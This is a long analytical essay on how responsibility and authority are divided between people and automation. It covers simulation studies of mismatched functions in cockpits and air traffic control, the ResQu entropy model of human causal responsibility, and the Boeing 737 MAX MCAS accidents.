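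Assigned duties are the most difficult case for people who supervise machines or other people. Van de Poel and Sand argue that a person with such a duty need not be able to guarantee the result. The director of a public transport company is responsible for passengers' safety and can fulfil this duty by hiring qualified drivers, buying safe vehicles and having them inspected. The duty is reasonable as long as the director can ensure safety under normal circumstances, even if a terrorist attack occurs that the director could not have prevented.

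But what counts as normal depends on the job. Failures that are abnormal for the transport director are normal for a supervisor whose only task is to catch them. A supervisor who can intervene successfully only when nothing is wrong therefore fails van de Poel and Sand's test. Being able to prepare is enough for the director, whose duty is to arrange things in advance, but it is enough for the supervisor only if the preparation makes timely intervention possible.

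The powers to refuse, delegate and insure affect responsibility differently. A person who cannot refuse has not really consented, and Champagne and Tonkens accept that someone forced to sign the agreement they propose would not be liable. A person who delegates work can still have a duty to choose and supervise whoever does it. Insurance transfers the cost of an accident but, as Adams points out, does not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

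After the co-pilot's sudden mistake above the runway, the captain has to explain what happened and may owe the passengers an apology, and the airline has to compensate the injured. Whether the captain deserves blame depends on what he or she did earlier. A captain who let an unprepared co-pilot attempt a difficult landing made a bad decision while still in control. A captain who had good reason to trust the co-pilot, and no time to react, made no such mistake.

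## Counting mismatches in models of work

A duty to supervise a machine is reasonable only if the supervisor has time to do the necessary checking. Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim, Karen Feigh and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a way to estimate, before anyone builds the equipment, how much checking a proposed division of work would create. Johnson explains the method and applies it to an airliner's descent and approach in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, the final report of a NASA-funded project that ran from 2006 to 2010.

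### How the simulation works

The simulation framework, Work Models that Compute, describes work in terms of resources and actions. A resource is a feature of the aircraft or its surroundings that has a value, such as airspeed. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one moment, and it reads some resources and sets others. For example, when a pilot controls the speed by hand, the action reads the airspeed and changes it. If the automation controls the speed, the model needs a new resource, the target airspeed, and the pilot has a new action, updating the target. Controlling airspeed is "taskwork", which the flight requires no matter who does it, while updating the target is "teamwork", which exists only because two agents share the job.

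Each action has a duration, a priority and a time when it is next due. It also has two labels, one for the agent that carries it out and one for the agent responsible for its outcome. The program sorts all the actions by time and runs whichever is due next. That action then sets its next run time and goes back into the list.

The timing of the work therefore depends on the flight. The model schedules a pilot's next check on progress towards a waypoint, a fixed point on the route, by dividing the remaining distance by the aircraft's maximum speed. If the waypoint is 20 nautical miles away and the maximum speed is 300 knots, the next check comes after four minutes. If the aircraft has flown at only 250 knots, it still has 3.3 nautical miles to go, and the following check comes 40 seconds later.

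The modeller groups related actions into functions, such as controlling the waypoints. A function is mismatched when the automation performs it but the pilot is responsible for it. The static measure is the number of mismatched functions, which the modeller can count without running the model. The dynamic measure is the number of monitoring actions that the mismatches add during a simulated flight, and the time those actions take.

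In these studies, "authority" means only being assigned a task, so the static measure does not test the consistency rule directly. Let *R* again be the set of functions a person is responsible for, and let *E* be the set the person performs. The static measure counts the functions in *R* that are not in *E*, while the consistency rule compares *R* with *U*, the set of functions the person is permitted to perform. An airline pilot who may take over any function at any time has no responsibility outside *U*, but could still have several mismatches. A high score means that the pilot has a lot to check before knowing whether to take over.

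### An arrival at Los Angeles

The NASA-funded study simulated a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet to 150 feet on its way to a runway at Los Angeles International Airport. It compared four ways of dividing the work:

| Allocation | Who does what | Mismatched functions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Controllers send instructions directly to the flight management computer, which plans and flies the descent | 3: vertical profile, waypoints, communication with controllers |
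| Mostly automated | The pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer | 2: vertical profile, waypoints |
| Mixed | The computer follows the route horizontally, and the pilot sets altitude and speed targets | 1: waypoints |
| Mostly manual | The pilot sets targets for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot follows them | 0 |

The highly automated version was a proposal that nobody had yet implemented. In it, the pilot has to confirm the computer's target altitude and speed, check which waypoint is active, and confirm the instructions that arrived by data link. The last check is unnecessary once the pilot receives the instructions personally.

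The researchers ran each allocation in an ordinary descent and in three abnormal ones: a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Each abnormal descent had three versions. The simulated pilot could handle at most 3, 7 or 50 actions at once, with 50 being effectively unlimited.

The pilot also had one of three "cognitive control modes", or styles of managing the work. An opportunistic pilot responds only to immediate needs, a tactical pilot checks the instruments in a regular pattern, and a strategic pilot also tries to anticipate what will happen next. Combining 10 scenarios, 4 allocations, 3 capacities and 3 modes gave 360 simulated flights.

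### The checks that the pilot dropped

The two most automated allocations required the most monitoring because of mismatches. Johnson reports that the pilot dropped this extra monitoring entirely in the opportunistic mode, and also dropped it when they reached the limit of their capacity. The report is inconsistent about the tactical mode. In one passage, tactical and strategic pilots do the same amount of mismatch monitoring, but in another, only the strategic pilot seemed to manage all of it.

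These results follow largely from how the researchers built the simulated pilot. The opportunistic pilot had only two monitoring actions, for altitude and descent speed. Most monitoring also had a lower priority than other work, so an overloaded pilot would postpone it first. The simulation can estimate when a pilot with these habits would run out of capacity and which checks would then be missed, but it cannot show that real pilots neglect monitoring when they are busy.

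The simulation also gives little evidence about the harm that missing checks would do. In the tailwind scenario, the aircraft broke the same number of altitude and speed restrictions in the two most automated allocations whatever the pilot's mode, so a pilot who skipped the checks did no worse. With a late descent clearance, strategic pilots broke fewer restrictions in these allocations, but the model had them slow down in advance when the clearance was overdue, which may explain the difference. A responsible pilot checks the automation mainly in case it malfunctions, and none of the scenarios included a malfunction.

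### Where more automation did better

On several other measures, the allocations with more mismatches had better results:

| Allocation | Mismatched functions | Pilot actions per flight | Interruptions per flight | Time away from commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 543 | 0.18 | 146 s |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 544 | 0.22 | 147 s |
| Mixed | 1 | 902 | 0.99 | 161 s |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 773 | 1.03 | 157 s |

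The action counts come from flights in which the pilot had effectively unlimited capacity. An interruption is an alert from the automation while the pilot is working through a checklist or briefing. Interruptions occurred about once every five flights in the two more automated allocations and about once per flight in the other two. Johnson attributes the difference to speed control, because one of the alerts appears when the aircraft is more than 10 knots too fast. The aircraft also spent less time away from the commanded speed in the more automated allocations, although the difference was under 10%. Some deviation is unavoidable, since an aircraft needs time to reach a new target speed.

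The mixed allocation had only one mismatch but gave the pilot the most to do. The pilot had to set the vertical targets by hand, as in the mostly manual allocation, and also monitor the computer's horizontal navigation. A designer who looked only at the mismatch score would expect this allocation to be less demanding than the two above it in the table.

The highly automated pilot performed about 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one. Johnson nevertheless concluded that automation had changed the nature of the work without reducing the total, partly because this difference was not statistically significant. That test only weakly supports the conclusion, because each average combines 30 flights across all three cognitive modes, which differ greatly in how much monitoring they include. The standard deviations were 327 actions for the highly automated flights and 577 for the mostly manual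 ones. Comparing the allocations within each mode would have been more informative. A better reason for caution about equating fewer actions with less work is Johnson's observation that each action in the automated allocations may occupy the pilot for longer.

More automation did not always keep the aircraft closer to its planned vertical path. After a late descent clearance, the aircraft was more than 400 feet off the path for about 620 to 650 seconds in the two more automated allocations, compared with about 435 seconds in the other two. The model assumed that pilots would not notice a descent-rate limit programmed into the computer. With an unexpected tailwind, the more automated allocations did better because the computer corrected the path continuously, while the pilot did so at intervals.

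An allocation without mismatches can also require more than the pilot is able to do. When the pilot could handle only three actions at once, the pilot had to delay or interrupt some of the work of flying, as well as monitoring, under the mixed and mostly manual allocations. Under the mostly manual allocation, the pilot performs everything the pilot is responsible for in the model, but the pilot's authority can still exceed the pilot's ability, which violates the second half of the consistency rule.

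### Pilots and controllers at Schiphol

The next studies divided the work between aircraft and the ground. Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. One arrived from the west and two from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams then merged. In an abnormal version, the western aircraft asked to land first, so the other two had to take a longer path.

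The researchers grouped the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and management of the horizontal route. They then defined five ways to allocate the blocks, ranging from the controller having all of them to the flight crews having all of them. They applied these five allocations to both authority, in the sense of carrying out the work, and responsibility, and tested all 25 combinations.

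Here, whenever one agent carried out an action for which another was responsible, the software automatically gave the responsible agent a monitoring action immediately afterwards, so the modeller did not have to think of every check in advance. The software also recorded when the checks occurred. In one combination, the controller had peaks of work between 350 and 480 seconds into the simulation, and periods of heavy monitoring began at 100, 180 and 480 seconds. An average over the whole arrival would hide these variations.

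Ijtsma and colleagues concluded that the total demand on an agent (its own work plus monitoring) depended more on how responsibility was allocated than on how authority was. But their counting rule, as they describe it, treats the two equally. An agent's total is the number of actions it carries out plus the number it is responsible for but does not carry out. A controller who carries out 100 actions and is responsible for none therefore has the same total as one who carries out none and is responsible for all 100. Since the study used the same five allocations for authority and responsibility, exchanging the two should leave each agent's total unchanged.

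The rule does support a narrower conclusion than that. A controller who is responsible for everything has the same total of actions and checks however much work the crews take over, because each action the controller gives away adds a check. A designer who counts only the actions would wrongly predict that the controller's load would fall.

*Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility in Novel Air* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) reports a fuller version of the study, with 52 simulations, 50 of which covered the 25 combinations in both normal and abnormal conditions. In the most extreme combinations, one side did all the work and the other was responsible for all of it, so monitoring doubled the total number of actions.

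Monitoring also requires information. The simulation recorded a transfer whenever an agent needed a value that another agent had set. The work itself required the most transfers when authority was spread fairly evenly between air and ground. Monitoring added many more, and could require more transfers than the work being monitored.

The last two simulations tested a deliberately incoherent allocation, in which air and ground alternated on closely related actions and every action was mismatched. For example, one agent would calculate a detour and the other would fly it. Splitting related actions this way greatly increased the number of information transfers. The simulation assumed that information arrived instantly, but Bhattacharyya notes that such an allocation may be particularly sensitive to delays.

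### Choosing an allocation by optimisation

All these simulations evaluate allocations that a person has proposed. Bhattacharyya also developed a method for finding new ones. It represents the work as a network in which each action is a point, weighted by how often the action runs. A line joins two actions if one reads a value that the other sets, and its weight is the number of times this happens. Dividing the network into two groups, air and ground, assigns each action to one side. The total weight of the lines between the groups measures how much information the two sides must exchange to do the work.

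The method takes responsibility as given and adds monitoring wherever the division creates a mismatch. The added monitoring can change which division is best. Suppose the ground is responsible for three actions, P, Q and S. During an arrival, P and Q exchange 8 values, and Q and S exchange 2. P runs 5 times and S 20 times. The ground has too much to do and must hand either P or S to the aircraft.

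If only the work itself matters, handing over S is better, because it requires 2 transfers and handing over P requires 8. But the ground remains responsible and must check whichever action it hands over. If each check needs one piece of information, checking adds 20 transfers for S and 5 for P. Handing over P is then better, because it requires 13 transfers in total and handing over S requires 22.

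The Schiphol operation had 25 actions, which air and ground can divide in about 34 million ways. Bhattacharyya searched these with a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far. He solved 60 versions of the problem, using two objectives, five allocations of responsibility and six settings for workload limits. One setting had no limit, while others required air and ground to have equal workloads or capped the ground's work.

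One objective was to minimise the exchange of information, which would make the operation less vulnerable to hacking. When one side was responsible for everything and had no workload limit, the algorithm assigned all the work to that side, which removed every mismatch. When Bhattacharyya capped the ground's own work at 850 actions, the algorithm had to assign some actions to the aircraft, and the ground had to monitor them. A limit on what the responsible agent can do may therefore make some mismatch unavoidable, unless someone also reassigns the responsibility.

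The other objective was to maximise the exchange of information, so that each side would know what the other was doing and could catch its errors. With no workload limit, the algorithm then gave all the work to the side that was not responsible for it. On average, these solutions required nearly three times as much information transfer as those for the first objective, and created more work in total.

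Bhattacharyya points out that designers may create a mismatch on purpose, because a second agent who checks the work adds safety. The mismatch is useful redundancy if that agent has the time, information and ability to check properly. Otherwise, the agent is responsible for errors they are unlikely to catch, even though the number of mismatches is the same.

Some of the solutions would be awkward for people to use. In one, the algorithm had one side calculate the distance to the runway for two of the aircraft and the other side calculate it for the third. This reduced information exchange while keeping the workloads equal, but the controller would have to remember which aircraft was the exception, and the objective included no penalty for that.

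The algorithm also could not change who was responsible. It could remove a mismatch by moving work towards the responsible agent, but it could not recommend relieving that agent of responsibility instead.

### What the scores assume

The mostly manual allocation at Los Angeles scores zero only because of an assumption about the autopilot, which still controls the aircraft's heading, vertical speed and airspeed. Johnson reasons that if the autopilot is certified for these basic tasks, one may treat it as both performing them and responsible for them.

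This conflicts with the FAA's rule on the pilot in command. Johnson's own report also says that automation has no sense of responsibility and that human operators are responsible for the final outcome. Certification might justify holding the manufacturer responsible if the autopilot fails to hold a heading, but the responsible party would still be someone other than the agent performing the task.

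If the pilot is also responsible for the three basic functions, every score rises by three, to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order of the allocations does not change, but none is free of mismatches. The dynamic measure would also change. The simulated pilot already monitored heading, altitude and descent speed, but the study classed this as ordinary monitoring because it did not count those functions as mismatched.

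The scores also depend on how the modeller groups the actions. In the mostly manual allocation, the automation still calculates the distance to the current waypoint, but the model counts control of the waypoints as entirely the pilot's function. Splitting that function in two could add a mismatch without changing anything in the cockpit. Johnson gives a similar warning about a related measure of how coherently the work is divided, and recommends using it only to compare allocations within the same model. The same warning applies to mismatch counts.

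Every mismatch counts the same, whatever its consequences. A measure of risk would need at least three more quantities: the probability *p* that the automation performs the function wrongly, the probability *c* that the responsible person corrects the error in time, and the harm *H* that follows if nobody does. The expected harm from a mismatched function would then be:

*p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*

Suppose that one function goes wrong once in 1,000 flights and the pilot corrects 90% of the errors, while another goes wrong once in 100,000 flights and the pilot corrects half. Uncorrected errors then occur once in 10,000 flights for the first and once in 200,000 for the second. Each function adds one to the static score, although the first is 20 times as risky if the harm is equal. The pilot is worse at catching errors in the safer function, so a measure of the pilot's ability alone would not be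 enough to compare the risks.

The dynamic measure captures part of the difference, because frequent or long checks add more to it. But it measures the work that responsibility creates, not whether that work succeeds. In the Schiphol study, Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately made the monitoring actions empty placeholders and had the agents carry out everything immediately and without errors. If perfect agents would be overloaded, the problem lies in the division of work, and better training will not remove it. But an allocation that perfect agents can manage may still be too much for people.

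The number of checks is also an assumption. An experienced controller would probably not check every action of every crew, and one look at a screen may cover several. But a proper check may require reviewing all the information the other agent used. Bhattacharyya describes a lower bound, in which the monitor looks at a single sign that the result is good, and an upper bound, in which monitoring requires as much information as the task itself.

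### Comparing the model with people

Johnson considered the measures validated if they captured problems that earlier research had described. This is an easy test for mismatches, because the static score counts functions that the automation performs but the pilot is responsible for, so it has to rise as designers create more of them. Pritchett and others had tested the model of the 747's autopilot in earlier studies with human participants, but those studies support the simulated flying more than the simulated monitoring.

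Johnson recommended comparing the results with real operations or with people in simulators. The simulated pilot stayed in one cognitive mode for the whole flight and never forgot an interrupted task. The study also counted tasks rather than measuring workload, because the researchers had no data on how demanding each task was.

In several of the earlier simulator experiments that Bhattacharyya reviews, controllers managed some of the aircraft while the crews of others were responsible for keeping their own distance. Pilots generally liked the arrangement, but controllers reported more work and worried about safety. They tended to take the task back when they thought a crew was waiting too long to resolve a conflict. This is some indirect evidence that delegating a task can leave the person who delegated it with more to do. However, unlike the simulated controllers, who only monitor, these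 controllers intervened early, so the crews sometimes lost the authority they had received.

Other experiments in the same review had the opposite result. When crews managed their own spacing during merging, controllers gave fewer instructions and had less work. Under the Schiphol counting rule, a controller who remains responsible for every action should have no less work. Either the controllers in these experiments were no longer responsible for all of the spacing, or they trusted the crews enough to check less often than the rule assumes. An experiment to find out which would have to keep the tasks the same, change only who is responsible, and record how often people check.

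## Measuring how much the human determines the outcome

Counting the mismatched functions in a cockpit doesn't show whether the pilot's checks change anything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to estimate a person's causal responsibility, meaning the share of the outcome that comes from the person's contribution, as distinct from the duties of the person's role. Douer and Meyer wanted designers to be able to calculate this share in advance, as an average over the situations in which people will use a system.

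### Entropy and the formula

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible results of an event have probabilities *p*, the entropy of the event is:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The symbol Σ means to add up the terms for all possible results, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns something else. If a friend sees the fair coin land and truthfully reports the result, the remaining entropy is 0, but if the friend is only guessing, it is still 1 bit.

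Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as a ratio of two entropies:

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ H(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that the human and the automation together carry out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the automation's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". The first entropy is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains when all the *Y* variables are known, and the model attributes all of this uncertainty to the human. The ratio is 0 if the *Y* variables completely determine *Z*, and 1 if they do not help to predict it at all.

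The formula is simpler for an alarm whose advice a person can accept or reject. The action is always the person's choice, *X*, so the human share is H(*X* | *Y*) ÷ H(*X*), where *Y* is the alarm's signal.

### A weak alarm and a strong alarm

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a simulated factory inspection in which 40% of the items are defective. Defective items tend to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlap. An inspector sees each item and a red or green signal from an alarm, then accepts or rejects the item. The inspector gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for rejecting an intact item, and loses 2 for accepting a defective one.

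Suppose that the inspector judges length about as well as the weak alarm detects defects, knows how reliable each alarm is, and always makes the choice with the best expected score. The model's equations then give these results:

| | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items flagged | 69% | 87% |
| Intact items flagged | 31% | 13% |
| Flagged items that the inspector rejects | 79% | 98% |
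| Unflagged items that the inspector rejects | 16% | 1.3% |
| Entropy of the inspector's choice | 0.99 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Entropy left once the signal is known | 0.68 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Human share | 69% | 12% |

The weak alarm flags 46% of all items. Of these, 79% are rejected and 21% accepted, which gives an entropy of 0.74 bits. Of the other 54%, 16% are rejected and 84% accepted, which gives 0.63 bits. The weighted average is 0.46 × 0.74 + 0.54 × 0.63 = 0.68 bits, and dividing this by 0.99 gives 69%. The same steps for the strong alarm give 12%.

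In both cases, the inspector makes every final decision and has the authority to overrule any signal. But a rational inspector overrules the weak alarm on about 18% of items and the strong one on fewer than 2%. The 12% share is higher than the proportion of items on which the inspector overrules the strong alarm because a rare but unpredictable choice adds more entropy than its frequency suggests.

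Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the human share always falls as the automation gets better at telling the two kinds of item apart, and rises as the human gets better at it. In their main numerical example, the share drops below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each action or can only veto it, because the operator has the same information in both cases. This result doesn't account for time limits, and an operator with two seconds to veto an action may not be able to do so.

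### What people did

Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts by having 60 students perform the inspection task with both alarms. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that they could judge items only about as well as the weak alarm. The other half could judge about as well as the strong one. Each student inspected 100 items with each alarm, the first 50 mainly for practice. Douer and Meyer calculated the measured share by applying the formula to the students' actual choices. To measure felt responsibility, they asked students to rate statements about how much they had relied on the alarm and whether they could have done as well without it.

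| Student's own ability | Alarm | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured shares rose and fell as predicted, but the low-ability students with the strong alarm kept almost four times the predicted share. They overestimated their own ability, which made their decisions worse. On the researchers' sensitivity scale, these students and the alarm together scored 2.0, while the alarm alone scored 2.3, so the students would have done better to follow it every time.

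In a second experiment, 30 other students, all with low ability, used two strong alarms. One matched the students' priorities. The other, mismatched alarm almost never missed a defect but also flagged 65% of intact items. The model predicts that people should rely much less on an alarm whose priorities differ from their own, even if it is more sensitive than they are. The students' predicted share in determining the outcome was 73% with the mismatched alarm and 12% with the matched one. The measured shares were 85% and 43%.

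The model is better at ranking designs than at forecasting how much a person will contribute. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, its predicted shares correlated at 0.98 with the measured shares, but a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In both conditions with a predicted share of 12%, the measured share was more than 30 percentage points higher.

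How responsible the students felt also closely followed the measured share (a correlation of 0.94), although it seemed to depend mostly on how good they thought the alarm was. These students were rating their contribution, whereas the drivers in the Delft simulator rated whether they felt responsible for the driving task. Students in the inspection study also rated a statement closer to the one the drivers rated, "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." In the first experiment, average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 with the weak alarm, and 4.3 or 5.0 with the strong one, depending on the students' ability. Even students whose predicted share was 12% leaned slightly towards agreeing.

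*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) repeated the low-ability task with 30 pairs of students, with one student inspecting and the other watching. The measured shares were again too high, at 81% with the weak alarm and 49% with the strong one. The inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak alarm and 2.5 with the strong one, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers noticed that the strong alarm left the inspector with less to contribute, but they adjusted their ratings for this less than the inspectors did.

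Nearly all participants in these studies were engineering students or other undergraduates, and they learned after every item whether they had been right. Supervisors of real automation seldom get such feedback, so they may misjudge their own abilities even more.

Later work has relaxed some of the original model's assumptions, including that the person's abilities stay constant. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) modelled decisions that develop over time and found that the human share is sensitive to changes in the person's ability to detect a problem, for example through fatigue. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, they also adapted the model to include how the automation's role is presented to users, and tested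 it with 400 participants. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines how people perceive causation instead of calculating it. When the researchers described an AI system as a language model plus a component that acts, people judged the acting component to be more of a cause.

### Averages and single accidents

The human's average share in determining outcomes may be a poor guide to one accident. If an inspector with a 12% share overrules a correct red signal and lets a defective item through, that decision was entirely the inspector's. Douer and Meyer acknowledged in 2019 that their measures did not deal with single past events.

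Douer and Meyer replied in a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which proposed two measures for a single decision. The first compares three estimates of the probability of a problem: one from the automation's information alone, one from the person's own observations, and one from both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the person's share of the information. The second measures how reasonable the person's choice was, given everything they knew at the time.

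In their example, an alarm indicates a signal. The probability that the signal is real is 72% based on the alarm alone, but only 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the person ignores the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. Although the person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, the decision was fully reasonable because ignoring the alarm had a far better expected result.

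The second measure has a technical weakness because its score depends on the units used for payoffs. It divides *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one. If the chosen action is worse by 1 unit, its score is *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. Recording the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size raises the difference to 10 and lowers the score to about 0.00005. An investigator could therefore make a slightly inferior choice look defensible or absurd by choosing the units. The test of whether an action was the best available does not have this problem.

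### High scores without useful control

The formula measures how independent a person's choices are of the automation, which is not the same as control. An inspector who ignores both the item and the alarm and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, a human share of 100%, because the alarm's signal does not reduce the uncertainty about the choice. An inspector who always does the opposite of what the alarm advises gets 0%, because the signal predicts every choice.

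The predicted share avoids both cases because its calculation assumes a rational person who makes the best use of the available information. The measured share does not exclude them. The low-ability students with the strong alarm had a larger share than was optimal under the model and made worse decisions as a result. A designer who tried to maximise the measured share could inadvertently encourage people to interfere. The 2023 measure of reasonableness would expose a bad coin toss in a single case, but one would have to report it alongside the share.

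### A small share and a duty to watch

Another objection is that some people are employed specifically to handle rare cases. Suppose that an automated system chooses each of two actions equally often and that its supervisor, for reasons the system cannot detect, reverses one choice in 10,000. The supervisor's share would be only about 0.15% even if every reversal prevented a fatal crash, because the formula does not account for how much harm is at stake.

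Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied such a job at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and the operator ruins a container of milk. Since only about one alert in 4,000 is false, the cheapest policy is to always comply. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost of complying is about 11 shekels, compared with about 750 in lost production for walking over to check. Under this policy the signal determines every action, so the operator's calculated share is zero.

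The researchers described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. The fifth respondent, a control-room operator, assigned the operator little responsibility. In the third incident, an operator doubted a correct alert and went to check it, and three of the five held the operator responsible for the delay. This resembles the double bind in *Behind Human Error*. Douer and colleagues call the responses anecdotal.

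The shift supervisor had an argument, however, because the supervisor in the first incident had filled the container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation leaves out this option and compares only complying with going to look. But a call before every flush would prevent an average loss of only about 1.3 shekels per alert, so it would be worthwhile only if it took almost no time. The operator's duty might reasonably include calling when there is a specific reason for doubt, but hardly at every alert.

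Douer and Meyer say that their model describes human involvement and does not prescribe it, and they do not claim that a small causal share cancels a duty. In their view, designers and regulators should examine gaps between a person's duties and causal share, which they warn can expose people to unjustified liability and self-blame.

Whether a duty to watch is fair depends on how often the person can correct the automation when it is wrong. In the inspection example, the rational inspector corrects about 38% of the weak alarm's errors but only about 7% of the strong alarm's. The inspector could catch more of the strong alarm's errors only by overruling it more often when it is right, which would lower the expected score. An employer therefore cannot expect this inspector both to make the best decisions and to catch the alarm's mistakes. The supervisor who correctly reverses one choice in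 10,000 determines much less of the outcome but may be able to catch every error, and can fairly have a duty to do so.

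## Mismatches in the cockpit

A captain's duty to watch the automation covers the whole flight. The US rule, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. AOPA explains that the pilot may also depart from other regulations in an emergency that requires immediate action. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the international rules of the air, likewise gives the pilot in command final authority and makes them responsible whether or not they are handling the controls.

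Legally, a captain's authority is as broad as their responsibility. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) grants airline captains "full control and authority", but no regulation can ensure that they have control. New software can make a captain's final authority much harder to use without changing their legal responsibility.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8, which has larger engines than earlier 737s. These affected how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee,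 Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack seemed too high, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The pilots had three ways to oppose it:

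| Pilot's action | Effect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raised the nose but did not stop the stabiliser | In earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active |
| Press the trim switches on the column | Stopped or reversed the stabiliser | MCAS could start again five seconds later |
| Turn off the stabiliser's electric trim with the cutout switches | Stopped MCAS for good | The crew had to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser and then trim by hand |

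Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the flight crew manuals or included it in pilot training. The cockpit also gave no warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because a software error had disabled the message on aircraft without an optional indicator.

In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a malfunction. Following FAA guidance, it assumed they would respond within three seconds. It also assumed they would use the trim switches to fully reverse the stabiliser's movement. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they expected crews to re-trim each time. Boeing classified the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to do more detailed analyses that might have revealed the dependence on one sensor.

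In the simulator tests behind this assessment, the stabiliser moved by 0.6 degrees, the original limit. The final version of MCAS could move it by 2.5 degrees at low speed. According to KNKT, it would move 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, MCAS would reach the original limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who responded after eight seconds would have to undo the same 0.6 degrees as one who responded after three. Under the new limit, the slower pilot would have to undo about 2.2 degrees and the faster one about 0.8. Raising the limit therefore made the pilots' reaction time much more important, but Boeing had not tested the larger movement.

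### What the two Lion Air crews did

The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. He then kept the aircraft under control by trimming against each activation. He did not explain how much trimming this took when he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little. In one activation, MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds (46 kg), and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

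A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. They did not know about MCAS either, but their captain turned off the electric trim after the aircraft repeatedly failed to climb properly. One could argue that the pilots of Flight 610 also had the ability to save their aircraft, and that they and their passengers died because of poor flying.

But a third pilot in the cockpit warned the earlier crew that the aircraft was diving, and an engineer had briefed them about its recent sensor trouble. Their captain then left the stall warning and the runaway stabiliser out of his maintenance log entry, so the next crew did not learn about either. The earlier flight shows that a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS, but not that Boeing could count on every crew to do so.

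KNKT criticised the crew of Flight 610. Pilots must know the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed by heart, but the first officer took about four minutes to find the checklist after the captain first asked for them. His training records already contained comments about similar problems. The captain did not clearly divide the work, and air traffic control added to the crew's workload by ordering eight heading changes. KNKT's ninth contributing factor, as reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, combines the difficulty of the situation with weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication.

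Boeing's part was larger. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) describes a series of factors that started with the software's design. KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said "everything points back to the manufacturer" (*Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, The Phnom Penh Post). But his committee's formal purpose was to prevent accidents, and it expressly declined to assign blame or liability.

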